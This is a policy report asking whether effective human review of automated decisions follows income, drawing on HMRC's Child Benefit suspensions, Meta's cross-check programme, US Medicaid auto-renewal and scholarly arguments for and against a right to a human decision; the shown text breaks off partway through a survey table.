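# Human review as a luxury good: who gets a person when a machine decides about benefits, taxes and care

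## What human review is, and how to tell whether it follows income

Human review means that someone who can change the outcome examines one person's case, before or after the decision takes effect. It matters most for automated decisions, meaning decisions about a person that software makes or largely determines before an official signs them. Public agencies and firms use this software to assess benefit claims, approve credit, sort job applications and look for fraud. Some of its decisions are wrong, and a person who receives a wrong adverse decision (one that refuses, cuts or reclaims something, or accuses someone of fraud) needs somebody who can correct it.

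The British tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), offers two very different kinds of human review. In 2023 Simon Pilbrow took a five-day family holiday in Vienna and flew back to Heathrow. Two years later HMRC wrote that it had no record of his return and had stopped his Child Benefit, a weekly payment to people raising children. It asked him to complete a 12-page form, The Detail reported in *HMRC 'urgently reviewing' flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*. HMRC had identified his case by matching Child Benefit records with Home Office data on air travel. Between August and October 2025 it used this matching to suspend payments to 23,794 claimants, and by April 2026 it had confirmed that 59% of them were eligible, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

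HMRC also compares wealthy people's tax returns with data on foreign bank accounts, and those data have gaps too. But some of these taxpayers have a customer compliance manager, an official who knows their finances in depth and is the single point of contact for them and their accountants. If a data match goes wrong, they already have someone to call. In February 2025, about 100 managers looked after some 15,000 taxpayers, according to the National Audit Office's *Collecting the right tax from wealthy individuals* (2025).

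The contrast is imperfect. Child Benefit goes to around 6.9 million families, not all of them poor. The 15,000 are only 2% of the people HMRC classes as wealthy (those with an income above £200,000 or assets above £2 million), and its wealthy team sent standard letters to 60,300 taxpayers in 2023–24. The two cases therefore leave open whether richer people can more easily reach someone with the time, information and power to correct an automated decision.

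### Where software enters, and where a person can

The oldest kind of automated decision applies fixed rules. Officials or legislators write the rule, and programmers turn it into code. The Home Office match worked this way, flagging claimants whose travel data showed them outside the UK for more than 12 weeks. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a book on fairness in machine learning, lists common problems with such systems. Programmers make mistakes or fill gaps in a vague policy with their own judgement, and people can give only the facts the software has a field for. In one system for allocating home carers, an assessor recorded that an applicant had no foot problems because the applicant was an amputee. An official with discretion, the freedom to decide a case on its circumstances where the rules leave room, could have taken the amputation into account.

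Other systems learn their rules from data. Some imitate past human judgements, as essay-grading software does. Others produce a risk score, which estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as commit fraud or miss a court date. A high score may lead to a flag, which marks the case for investigation but is not yet a decision. If the person has done nothing wrong, the flag is a false positive. Agencies also use scores as triage tools, ranking people to decide whom officials help, see or investigate first.

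Either sort of system can run to the end without an official, issuing the refusal or stopping the payment itself. Language models more often enter as assistants: the model reads a file and drafts a decision or recommends one, and an official signs, edits or rejects the draft. The draft arrives with its reasons already written out. That is convenient, but it carries a risk that the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes for explanations in general, namely that a coherent account can lend credibility to a flawed model. (The EDPS, or European Data Protection Supervisor, oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions.)

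A decision can count as automated even when a person signs it off. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making for Child Benefit, since staff manually suspended each payment. But the travel match had largely settled the matter by then, so these suspensions count as automated decisions under the definition above. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls this arrangement "quasi-automation", meaning that a person only rubber-stamps the machine's output. He points out that legal safeguards written for fully automated decisions may then not apply.

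A reviewer can examine a decision before it takes effect, afterwards if the person asks, or at a formal appeal. In the 2025 Child Benefit exercise, HMRC suspended payments before looking at claimants' evidence. If HMRC decided against them, claimants could request a Mandatory Reconsideration, in which HMRC looks at its decision again, and after that they could appeal. From March 2026 HMRC gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before it suspended payments. At 2026–27 rates a family with two children receives £44.95 a week, so waiting ten weeks for a correction leaves it about £450 short, even if HMRC later pays it all back.

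In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court considered whether welfare recipients were entitled to a hearing before their payments stopped. New York City let them contest a planned cut-off in writing to a senior official, but gave them a full hearing only after the money had stopped. The court held that the constitutional guarantee of due process required a hearing first, because someone with no other resources could lose the means to live while waiting. It also required that recipients be able to put their case orally to an impartial decision-maker, since most could neither write effectively nor get professional help. They could bring a lawyer, though the state did not have to provide one. The court gave welfare recipients a stronger procedure because they were poor, which is nearly the reverse of treating review as a luxury. It contrasted them with, among others, a taxpayer denied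 an exemption.

### Four conditions for effective review

Review is effective when the person affected can reach the reviewer, and the reviewer has enough time, the relevant facts and the authority to overturn the decision. The rest of this report uses these four conditions: access, time, information and authority.

They differ a little from the best-known academic list. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person supervising a system needs four things to reduce its risks: causal power (being able to make a real difference), epistemic access (knowing enough about the situation), self-control (being able to choose an action and carry it through) and fitting intentions (wanting to reduce the risk). All four describe the supervisor, but Pilbrow's first difficulty was getting someone to look at his case, and money seems most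 likely to help with that.

**Access** depends on practical details such as forms and telephone lines. In its letter to claimants who had travelled within the European Economic Area, HMRC asked more than 70 questions and requested evidence including return tickets, a school letter, bank statements and a summary from the family doctor. It had not asked its customer service specialists to help design the letters. After complaints mounted, it set up a dedicated team to take calls and let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents.

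**Time** can be so short that review is a formality. Wagner cites a figure from the EU's border agency that a border guard has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests remedies including a maximum workload for each shift and a rule that reviewers do no other work while reviewing.

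The Child Benefit case is the clearest example of how review depends on **information**. Travel records list intended journeys as well as real ones. Sharna Vincent received a letter after her family booked a trip to Portugal in October 2023 and cancelled it because of a serious illness, as The Detail reported in *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands without Child Benefit*. HMRC had known about this weakness. In its 2024 pilot, experienced staff searched payroll records for signs that a claimant was still working in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches before anyone lost a payment. When HMRC scaled up in 2025, those staff were not available. It judged the check too complicated for their temporary replacements and moved it to the end of the process. It later trained the new staff to do a simpler version, and by mid-November 5,327 families had their payments back.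 Staff were involved throughout, but when HMRC suspended payments they lacked the payroll records that would have exposed many of the errors.

**Authority** to override a system can exist only on paper. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers could override it, but according to the EDPS they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax data with welfare recipients' reported income and sent out debt notices. Staff could in theory override the system, but management set targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy.

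It is hard to say how common such failures are. The ICO (2026), Britain's data protection regulator, reports evidence that organisations implement "meaningful human involvement" inconsistently, which fits the cases above but gives no figure for how often they occur.

### The chance that an error gets corrected

The conditions combine in a simple formula:

*chance of correction = chance of reaching a reviewer × chance that the reviewer sees the error × chance that the reviewer can and does change the outcome*

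Each factor applies only if the step before it has succeeded. The first depends on access. The second depends on time, information and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Experiments have found this bias even in experienced radiologists. The third depends on whether reviewers have authority and whether their employer penalizes them for using it. Because the factors multiply, a value near zero in any of them brings the product close to zero.

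Suppose a system wrongly refuses the same payment to 100 poorer people and 100 richer people. Twenty of the poorer people and 80 of the richer people reach a reviewer. The same reviewers handle both groups. They notice the error in half the cases they see, and when they notice it, they reverse the decision four-fifths of the time. The chance of correction is therefore 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.08 for the poorer group and 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32 for the richer group, so eight poorer people and 32 richer people get their money.

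The overturn rate, the share of reviewed decisions that reviewers change, is 40% in both groups (8 of 20 in the poorer group and 32 of 80 in the richer). An agency that published only this rate would appear to treat everyone alike while correcting four times as many errors for the richer group. Better reviewers would not close the gap. Even if they noticed every error, the poorer group would get 16 corrections, half the 32 that the richer group already gets.

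The formula leaves out delay. HMRC finished 76% of its enquiries into eligible families by mid-November 2025 and 93% by the end of December, so nearly all of them got a correction eventually, some months late. It also leaves out cases where a reviewer overturns a correct decision. The National Audit Office thought confirmation by telephone had probably lowered the standard of evidence, so the 59% may include some people who did not qualify.

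### What "luxury good" means here

In economics, a luxury good is one for which demand rises by a larger percentage than income. If a household's income rises by 10% and its spending on restaurant meals rises by 15%, its income elasticity of demand for those meals is 1.5. A good with an elasticity above 1 is a luxury. Staple foods are usually below 1.

Human review mostly does not fit this definition, because people do not buy it. Agencies allot it through their staffing, their procedures and their choice of which cases go to an experienced official. People can buy help reaching and persuading a reviewer, and 73% of Britain's wealthy taxpayers have a tax agent. Calling human review a luxury good therefore means, more loosely, that effective review becomes easier to get as income rises, for the same kind of decision and a case of the same difficulty. Access need not rise more than proportionately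 with income.

People want protective review, which may correct a mistake made against them, but would rather avoid intrusive scrutiny, such as an investigator going through their bank statements. HMRC's compliance managers provide both. They help taxpayers get their returns right but also monitor them, and about 30% of the revenue that the wealthy team secured through compliance work in 2023–24 came from people who had a manager. A count of official hours per taxpayer would combine the two kinds of attention. A test of whether human review is a luxury good should count only the hours in which an official could change an outcome in the person's favour.

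The most direct evidence that human review follows income would come from a single programme in which people of different incomes suffer similar errors, but those with higher incomes are more likely to have them corrected. Changes over time could also support the claim, if an agency withdrew reviewers from a process that poorer people use, kept them in a comparable one for richer people, and left more errors uncorrected in the first. The claim would fail if the income gap vanished when researchers compared cases of equal difficulty, or if the extra attention richer people received was mostly scrutiny. It would also matter much less if reviewers corrected so few errors that reaching one made little difference.

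The main confounder is the difficulty of the case. Wealthy people often have several sources of income, along with businesses and property, and a complicated case may need an experienced official, whatever the person's wealth. HMRC says it assigns managers by complexity and by the opportunity for non-compliance. Only about half of the top 60 payers of Income Tax have a manager, which gives this some support, because all 60 would have one if wealth alone decided it.

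Still, the complexity of cases may not fully explain who gets human review. HMRC describes Child Benefit as a "fairly simple" benefit, yet it found that checking whether a claimant lived in Britain took more judgement than its temporary staff had. Work on wealthy taxpayers does not clearly bring a higher financial return either. HMRC projected a return of about £14 for every pound spent on the Child Benefit exercise, and reported about £15 per pound from its work on wealthy taxpayers in 2023–24, although the first figure is a five-year projection from a pilot and the second is the result for a single year. HMRC is now developing a tool to compare taxpayers who have a manager with similar taxpayers who do not. This could separate the effect of the manager from the complexity of the case, but only among wealthy taxpayers.

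## The view that human review has become a privilege of the well-off

Several critics of automation believe that people with money or influence already get human attention while everyone else gets software. *We All Hate AI, but if You're Poor, It Can Really Ruin Your Life*, published in The Nation in 2026, argues that "the human touch has become a luxury good" and says of AI that "it's the poor who are subject to its most consequential uses". On this view, governments bring AI into public programmes mainly to cut costs, and poor people rely on those programmes. The article concludes that "the less money you have to buy your way out of it", the more AI will govern your life. Common Dreams points out that a careless or biased caseworker harms a few hundred people at most, while faulty software can repeat one mistake across a whole state. Michigan's unemployment system accused tens of thousands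 of people of fraud without human review.

The phrase predates today's AI systems. In March 2019 the journalist Nellie Bowles published "Human Contact Is Now a Luxury Good" in the *New York Times*. She argued that ordinary people increasingly dealt with teachers, doctors and even companions through screens, while the rich paid to deal with human beings. She was writing about human contact in general, not about who could get a decision corrected.

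In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the American political scientist Virginia Eubanks studied software that decided on welfare claims in Indiana, ranked homeless people for housing in Los Angeles and scored families for risk of child abuse in Pittsburgh. She argues that such tools profile, police and punish poor people, much as 19th-century poorhouses did, and calls the result a "digital poorhouse". Agencies hold far more data on people who use public services than on people who pay privately, so the software mostly assesses poor people.

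### Lévesque's theory of analog privilege

Eubanks wrote about the people subject to these systems, while Maroussia Lévesque, a legal scholar at Harvard, wrote about the people who escape them in *Analog Privilege* (2024). Lévesque defines analog privilege as "the unearned ability to bypass AI, and instead benefit from personalized human treatment". This treatment includes decisions such as hiring or parole, everyday dealings such as reaching a customer service agent, and medical care.

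Her argument begins by separating beneficial systems from detrimental ones. A beneficial system saves people trouble. Automated border lanes, for example, began as a perk for elite frequent fliers and now admit anyone who passes a background check and pays a $100 application fee. A detrimental system looks for rule-breaking and punishes it, as welfare fraud detection does. Some systems do both, and Lévesque thinks their net effect tends to be detrimental. She then asks whether people are inside or outside each system, and whether they chose to be:

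| | Beneficial system | Detrimental system |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside** | Chose to opt in: power | Locked in: vulnerability |
| **Outside** | Locked out: vulnerability | Chose to opt out: power |

Writing on the "digital divide" usually treats access to technology as an advantage and exclusion as a handicap. That holds when the technology is beneficial, but when it is harmful, the powerful people are those who can stay out. Analog privilege is mainly this ability to avoid harmful technology.

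Lévesque names three harms that people in that cell avoid. Reductivism is software's tendency to judge a case on a few crude markers and miss its context. Determinism is its use of past data to predict people's futures, which makes it harder for them to change course. Digital voyeurism is its need for constant, intrusive data about them, as when employers track keystrokes and eye movements. A human reviewer can do a lot about reductivism, by considering facts the software had no field for, and something about determinism. Review does little about voyeurism and may make it worse, as HMRC's requests for bank statements did.

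Lévesque studies people who are spared from AI because research on its harms has mostly left them out, which hides part of how automation spreads. She draws on the writer Cory Doctorow's argument that institutions try out bad technology on prisoners, migrants and children first, because people with money and connections would complain and get the project stopped. If those people can opt out even after a system becomes widespread, they have less reason to complain about it. Lévesque also predicts that the double standard will cause resentment, but she doesn't measure this.

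Some of the examples in *The Future is Analog (If You Can Afford It)* (Lévesque 2024) concern avoiding software altogether, which is different from getting a person to review its decision. Child-protection software may flag families who seek mental health care through Medicaid, the US public health programme for people on low incomes. Families who pay a therapist themselves never enter the data, so no official has to examine their case and clear them. Similarly, companies often find executives through headhunters but sort other applicants with software. Both are advantages, but neither shows that richer people can more easily get a wrong decision reversed. Lévesque's case study of social media does deal with review.

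### Meta's cross-check programme

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its content rules when its Oversight Board looked into the matter. Meta funds the Board, which operates independently and reviews its moderation decisions. The Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* (2022) points out that even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes a day. Meta usually took down an ordinary user's post at once if software or a moderator judged that it broke the rules. Moderators had between 30 and 150 seconds for each post, according to Lévesque.

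Meta left posts up and sent them to further reviewers if they came from accounts on a special list. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed how this programme, called cross-check, worked in September 2021, using documents from a former employee, Frances Haugen. In 2020 the list covered 5.8 million accounts, less than 0.25% of active users according to Lévesque, including those of Donald Trump, Senator Elizabeth Warren and the footballer Neymar. Meta's staff called the favouritism "not publicly defensible" in a confidential 2019 review, according to Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program*. Soon after the *Journal*'s story appeared, Meta asked the Oversight Board for advice in *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021).

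A post from a listed account could go through up to five reviews. After the initial finding against it, a regional team that knew the local language and context reviewed it. If that team also thought the post broke the rules, a specialist team reviewed it again. Difficult cases went on to a wider group that included lawyers and communications staff, and a few reached Meta's global leadership. The process ended if any reviewer found the post acceptable. Meta could remove the post only after both the regional and specialist teams had found against it.

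This arrangement strongly favours the user. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a reviewer notices an error half the time. A post that Meta has wrongly identified as breaking the rules then has a 50% chance of surviving one further review. If two reviewers see it in turn and either can clear it, the chance is 1 − 0.5² = 75%, and with four reviewers it is about 94%. The same arithmetic applies to posts that really do break the rules. If each reviewer mistakenly clears such a post 10% of the time, it stays up in 19% of cases after two reviews and 34% after four. (Both calculations assume that reviewers judge independently, which colleagues passing a case up a hierarchy may not do.)

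Listed users also reached reviewers with more authority. Only the specialist team and those above it could make certain exceptions, such as leaving up a newsworthy post that broke the rules. Cross-check sent about one in 10,000 of the items Meta had identified for enforcement to that team. But the team sometimes lacked information, because it had no language or regional expertise of its own and relied on translations and notes from the regional teams.

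Delay helped the users on Meta's list for extra review, whereas it hurts a family waiting for Child Benefit. Meta took more than five days on average to reach a final decision on a listed user's post, about 12 days for posts from the United States and 222 days in the longest case. Most people who see a post see it while it is new, so a late removal achieves little. When Neymar posted intimate images of another person without consent, users viewed them 56 million times before Meta took them down. Meta's normal penalty was to disable the account, but it only removed the posts and later announced a streaming deal with him.

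In late 2021 Meta began to add a form of cross-check for everyone, in which an algorithm picked posts for a second look. In early 2022 reviewers overturned about 80% of the decisions they examined, so most of those posts had broken no rule. But the reviewers had to deal with listed accounts first. When there were too few reviewers, listed users' posts stayed online, but Meta took down an ordinary user's post, as it had originally decided, if nobody reviewed it within two to four days.

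Meta told the Board that cross-check protected people such as journalists in conflict zones and users who repost hate speech to condemn it. The Board thought the program was "more directly structured to satisfy business concerns". A business or media account could qualify by spending or generating enough money on Meta's apps, and Meta also considered how senior an executive would have to deal with a mistake. A dedicated team enrolled government officials, but Meta had no comprehensive way of finding the journalists and human rights defenders who needed protection. The United States and Canada accounted for 42% of the posts reviewed through the list and 9% of Facebook's monthly users. Meta's revenue per person there was about 12 times that in Asia-Pacific.

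It is unclear whether the extra layers led to better decisions. Meta judged the programme by its overturn rate, which ranged from 30% to 90% over a year for listed accounts. It gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether the final decisions were correct.

The Board made 32 recommendations. By its own classification, Meta agreed to implement 11 fully and 15 in part, declined five and agreed to study one. It promised to clear the backlog and to use reviewers who speak the relevant language wherever possible. It also said it would try to separate accounts protected in the public interest from those protected for business reasons. Meta said it was already removing some extremely harmful posts before the extra review finished. It refused to mark protected accounts publicly, to let users apply for protection, or to publish how many views rule-breaking posts get while they await review. In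 April 2024 it renamed the list-based review but kept it in place.

### Lawyers for some, software for others

Lévesque's other case study is legal help. In some US states, more than 80% of poor litigants go through evictions, debt claims and similar cases without a lawyer. In Washington, DC, 95% of landlords have a lawyer, but only 10% of tenants do. Lévesque expects cheap automated services to fill this gap with "economy-class" advice. She accepts that low-quality advice may be better than none, but worries that richer people will gain more because they can hire lawyers who also use AI.

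This argument has held up less well than the one about Meta. It depends partly on Lévesque's doubt, in early 2024, that language models could draw a real legal analogy, and the models have improved greatly since. But the gap in representation does not depend on the quality of the software. A lawyer cannot overturn a decision but can bring the case to someone who can and argue it there, so paying for a lawyer buys access to that person.

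### The count of 92 million

The Nation also cites a figure from TechTonic Justice, an American nonprofit that studies technologies harmful to low-income communities. According to the group's *Inescapable AI* (2024), 92 million low-income people in the United States have "some basic aspect of their lives decided by AI." That is essentially everyone with an income below twice the federal poverty line.

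TechTonic Justice reported how many low-income people are "exposed to AI-related decision-making" in each of several areas, such as health care, food aid, housing, work and school. Its figures include 73 million people in Medicaid, 42 million in the food aid programme SNAP and 39.8 million whose landlords use background screening systems. These groups overlap heavily, since Medicaid and SNAP alone add up to 115 million. Its definition of AI is broad, and its Social Security figure includes planned as well as current uses.

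The count is good evidence that poor Americans can hardly avoid automated systems. But it may include people whose claims are approved every year, and people whose caseworkers correct the system's mistakes. Some 30.6 million of the low-income people counted are exposed through private health insurance, where an insurer may have to approve a treatment in advance. Many better-off people also have private insurance and may face the same software. Because the count leaves them out, it can't show whether richer or poorer people find it easier to get a refusal reviewed.

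### Power, class and income

Under cross-check, Meta gave better human review to people who mattered to it, and income was at most one reason they mattered. Lévesque herself says that someone can be rich enough to avoid the automated welfare state but not famous enough for Meta's list, and she gives the climate activist Greta Thunberg as an example of someone with influence but not the wealth to match. Police forces have a similar privilege, but they use it to get posts removed rather than to protect them. When London's Metropolitan Police asked Meta to remove a drill music video from Instagram, specialist staff reviewed the request using internal guidance and took the video down. The Oversight Board later overturned that decision.

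Lévesque also allows that analog privilege may not follow class lines. A lawyer hoping to become a partner may work under monitoring software, while a middle-class family with private health insurance stays out of the child-protection data. She leaves it to later research to find the line between people who have the privilege and people who don't, but its position affects how far access to a person depends on income. If only a tiny elite can reach a person, a schoolteacher has no better access than a benefit claimant, and income makes no difference for most people. If the line separates people who depend on public programmes from people who do not, access changes most near the bottom of the income scale, and a billionaire has little advantage over the teacher. In neither case does access rise steadily with income, as the phrase "luxury good" suggests.

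Some special treatment may be justified. Reviewers are scarce, and the Board accepted that Meta could give priority to people such as journalists, whose posts matter to the public and are at high risk of wrongful removal. Lévesque supports exemptions based on the merits of a case, through a proposed "right to be an exception", but objects to those based on a person's status.

Meta's way of choosing whom to protect is the part of cross-check most likely to apply elsewhere. It assigned extra reviewers based partly on how much a mistake would harm the company rather than the user. A benefits agency that did the same would neglect claimants who have no lawyer and no way of reaching a senior official, even though a wrong decision may leave them without money for food. HMRC's conduct fits this pattern only partly, because the complaints that led to its telephone team came from ordinary families,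 who together made the errors too damaging to ignore.

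## The view that poor people need less official discretion, not more

In the 1950s and 1960s, caseworkers in the United States could search welfare recipients' homes, question them about their relationships and withhold aid from mothers whose conduct they disapproved of. Recipients complained of too much human attention, while the critics described so far mostly think poor people get too little. This history supports a different view of automation. In this view, discretion threatens poor people at least as often as it protects them, and they would do better under clear rules that entitle them to aid without anyone judging how they live.

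### Caseworkers at the door

Under "man in the house" rules, many states refused Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), then the main cash benefit for poor families, to mothers who had a relationship with a man. Officials treated the man as a substitute father who could support the children. Alabama did this even when the man had no legal duty to support the children and gave them nothing. The state introduced its rule in 1964, and in under three years the number of children on AFDC there fell by about 16,000, or 22%.

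Officials enforced such rules by searching homes without warning. In January 1963 Alameda County in California sent social workers to recipients' homes early in the morning to look for men, and it fired one social worker, Benny Parrish, for refusing to go. California's Supreme Court later sided with Parrish.

The US Supreme Court struck down Alabama's rule in *King v. Smith* (1968) but later let states make home visits a condition of welfare. In *Wyman v. James* (1971), a year after giving welfare recipients the right to a hearing, it let New York stop payments to Barbara James, a mother in the Bronx who had offered to provide information but would not let a caseworker visit her at home. The majority compared her to a taxpayer who loses a deduction after refusing to show an auditor proof of it. Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting, asked whether the court would have treated a rich farmer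 who received crop subsidies the same way.

Better-off people get much of their public support through the tax code, without a caseworker. An American homeowner can deduct mortgage interest by entering it on a tax return, and the lender has usually sent the tax authority the same figure. Employees pay no income tax on what their employers contribute to their health insurance, and they don't have to apply for this exemption. Neither tax break involves a home visit to check who lives there. Some poorer workers also receive support through the tax code, from the Earned Income Tax Credit, so whether people deal with a caseworker depends on how the support is paid as well as on their class.

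### From the caseworker to the system designer

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that officials who deal directly with the public, such as caseworkers and police officers, make policy in practice. They have too many cases, and their rules leave room for interpretation, so they decide who gets attention and leniency. One caseworker may overlook a late form that another would treat as a reason to stop payment.

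In 2002, the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how computers had changed official discretion at the Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. Officials had once decided cases themselves. Later they worked through screens that limited their choices, and eventually software handled routine cases without them. Discretion moved to the system's designers, who had to settle questions such as what counts as income. Their choices apply to everyone, so a claimant no longer depends on a particular caseworker's sympathy, but nobody handling the case can make an exception either.

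Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, points out that coding rules into software makes leniency harder. A caseworker could soften a rule for one family, but softening a coded rule means redesigning the system. Whether claimants gain from the change therefore depends heavily on the designers' choices.

### Renewing Medicaid without asking

Automatic entitlement means an agency grants or renews a benefit using data it already holds, without waiting for the person to apply. Medicaid renewal is a large example. States must regularly check that people still qualify, and they begin with existing records. These include wage data from state labour agencies and income data from other benefit programmes, according to TechTarget. If the records show that a person still qualifies, the state renews coverage without asking them for anything. Officials call this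 *ex parte* renewal. Otherwise the state sends a form or asks for more information, and people who do not reply can lose their coverage even if they are still eligible.

In May 2026, 5.7 million people were due for renewal in Medicaid and its companion programme for children, according to the *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility Operations and Enrollment Snapshot* (2026) from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicaid with the states. States renewed 48% of them automatically, or about 2.7 million people, and another 20% based on a form. They removed 15%, roughly 860,000 people, for procedural reasons such as a missing form, and found only 5% ineligible. The remaining 13% were still waiting at the end of the month.

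Some of the 860,000 had probably moved away or found other insurance, so not all of them lost coverage by mistake. Still, among people whose cases were finished and not renewed automatically, more than a third lost coverage without the state establishing that they were ineligible. Automatic renewal avoids this risk, and people don't have to look for a reviewer because there is no wrong decision to correct.

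Preventing errors can help more than improving access to review. In the earlier example, reviewers corrected eight of the 100 wrongful refusals in the poorer group. If that group had the same access as richer people, reviewers would correct 32, leaving 68 people unpaid. Suppose instead that access stayed the same but better use of data prevented 26 of the refusals. Reviewers would correct about six of the other 74, which also leaves 68 people unpaid. Automation that prevented more than about a quarter of the errors would therefore help poorer people more than quadrupling their access to a reviewer.

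The benefit depends on how each state sets up its system. In May 2026, automatic renewal rates ranged from 7% to 82% across states. The national rate was about 30% in April 2023, when states began checking everyone's eligibility for the first time in over three years, and it rose above 55% as they connected more data and automated more of the work, according to the National Association of Medicaid Directors. The federal government also gave states temporary waivers during this period that made automatic renewal easier. *H.R. 1 Readiness Tracker Update* (2026), from the Georgetown Center for Children and Families, reports that after the waivers expired in mid-2025, the rate fell within one quarter from 78.0% to 35.7% in California and from 74.4% to 26.8% in New Hampshire. Neither state had kept most of the waivers' flexibilities. Enrollees' circumstances are unlikely to have changed that much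 in three months, but many more of them now had to return a form.

From the start of 2027, many adults on Medicaid will need to renew every six months instead of every 12. States will also have to check their own data before asking people to prove that they meet new work requirements. KFF's *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies* suggests that states could reduce the paperwork by using data from the food aid programme SNAP.

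### Who pays for the software's mistakes

Governments also use software to take benefits away, and the case for removing discretion is much weaker there. Dedyaev compared six state and county systems and concluded that the most important design choice was who bore the cost of a false positive. Los Angeles County uses a predictive model to find people at risk of homelessness and offer them help. If the model picks the wrong person, the county spends money on someone who did not need help. In Michigan, when software wrongly accused people of unemployment fraud, they had to repay their benefits and pay a large penalty.

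This measure leaves out people whom the Los Angeles model wrongly ranks as low-risk. They may miss out on help, and the county doesn't bear the consequences. But the comparison shows that coded rules can be lenient when a government is paying and strict when it is looking for fraud.

Dedyaev also argues that systems drift towards control because agencies can count the money they save much more easily than the hardship they prevent. New York's labour department claimed to have prevented more than $36 billion in fraud, but could not document the figure for state auditors. Harsh systems are also difficult to undo. Michigan began its automated fraud findings with a single administrative decision, but dealing with the consequences took about nine years of lawsuits and legislation, and a $20 million settlement. These are only six cases, which Dedyaev chose to illustrate different parts of the theory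 and coded alone. They show how a system can become harsher, but not how often this happens.

### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Aziz Huq (2020), a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues in detail against giving everyone a right to have a person decide their case. *A Right to a Human Decision* begins with an example that seems to support such a right. Catherine Taylor of Arkansas could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when a conscientious official looked into it. Huq accepts that review helped Taylor but asks what would happen if everyone in her position could demand it.

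Huq expects wealth, knowledge and social class to influence who appeals. Some people with a good case would never come forward, while others would appeal although the system had correctly refused them. Reviewers could not always tell good cases from bad ones. A right to appeal might therefore correct errors made against richer people while giving some of them benefits they did not qualify for. In Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, he applies this to the predicted exam grades that British students received in 2020. If the predictions favoured wealthier schools, as critics alleged, individual appeals would let wealthy students challenge their low grades while leaving inflated grades in place.

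Huq shares the worry that richer people find it easier to reach a reviewer, but sees it as a reason not to rely on individual review. He offers no data on how large the effect would be. The effect also depends on people having to ask for a review. If an agency reviewed every refusal before it took effect, claimants' willingness to appeal would not affect who got a review.

Huq doubts that this would help either, because people make mistakes too. He points to federal criminal sentencing, where judges had to follow guidelines that worked like a simple algorithm until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, nearly doubling in some places, and some studies found wider racial disparities. This is good evidence that discretion can produce unequal treatment. It is less relevant to many benefit cases, where officials check facts, such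 as whether a family flew home, rather than make the kind of moral judgement that sentencing requires.

Huq also argues that benefit laws often list the facts that count, so a reviewer could do little with anything else a claimant brought up. That is true of circumstances the law ignores, but an agency can also be wrong about a fact the law does list, as HMRC was when travel records suggested that parents had left Britain for good. Huq would fix the data, because correcting one case at a time leaves the faulty system in place and may delay its repair. Better data would protect families in the future, but a family that had already lost its payments would still need someone to restore them.

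Huq disputes the common argument that human review respects people's dignity. He argues that a hurried official who judges a claimant's life can be more humiliating than a machine, and that dignity may sometimes require "insulation from human scrutiny". Welfare recipients face stigma, so an impersonal system might make claiming easier for them. The history of home searches supports him, although software can also intrude by collecting data about people's lives.

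Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human one. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet its industry's usual performance standards. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves much of the detail to later work. He would enforce the right mainly through compulsory audits or an ombudsman, so that people who never complain would benefit too. He would not use machines where there is too little data, nothing suitable to predict, or an ethical judgement to make.

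Audits would suit a problem like the one with the British travel data, which affected thousands of families in the same way. They are less useful for rare mistakes, which can still affect many people when a system decides enough cases. Those people still need a reviewer unless the auditor can reopen individual cases.

### Accuracy and being heard

Solove and Matsumi (2024) reject the idea that human failings justify handing decisions to machines. They argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms may never handle. Automation also tends to favour quantifiable facts, which can change what is being decided.

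Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, is closer to Huq. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, he predicts that people may eventually demand a right to machine decisions where these are better than human ones. Elsewhere he cites a 2011 study of Social Security judges in a single office, whose approval rates for disability claims ranged from under 10% to over 90%. A claimant's income could therefore depend on which judge got the case.

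But Coglianese also thinks that an accurate automated government could lack empathy. American courts decide how much procedure a person is due by weighing what that person stands to lose, how far extra safeguards would reduce errors, and what they would cost the government. A cheap and accurate system does well on this test even if nobody listens to the claimant. Coglianese therefore suggests a right to human empathy, under which agencies would have to provide someone to hear people out and help them when the stakes are high.

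Giving claimants an official who listens kindly but cannot change the outcome would meet a real need, though it isn't a substitute for review. Still, the official may learn that a record is wrong and pass the case to someone who can correct it.

### What benefit recipients prefer

Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain what they thought of AI decisions about benefits. The researchers, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and the Toulouse School of Economics, wanted to know how many extra wrongful refusals people would accept in return for a faster answer. They ran three surveys:

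| Survey | Participants | Choice | Time saved | Extra wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, February 2022 | 987 (20% benefit recipients) | Public servant or AI | 1–6 weeks of an 8-week wait | 5–30% |
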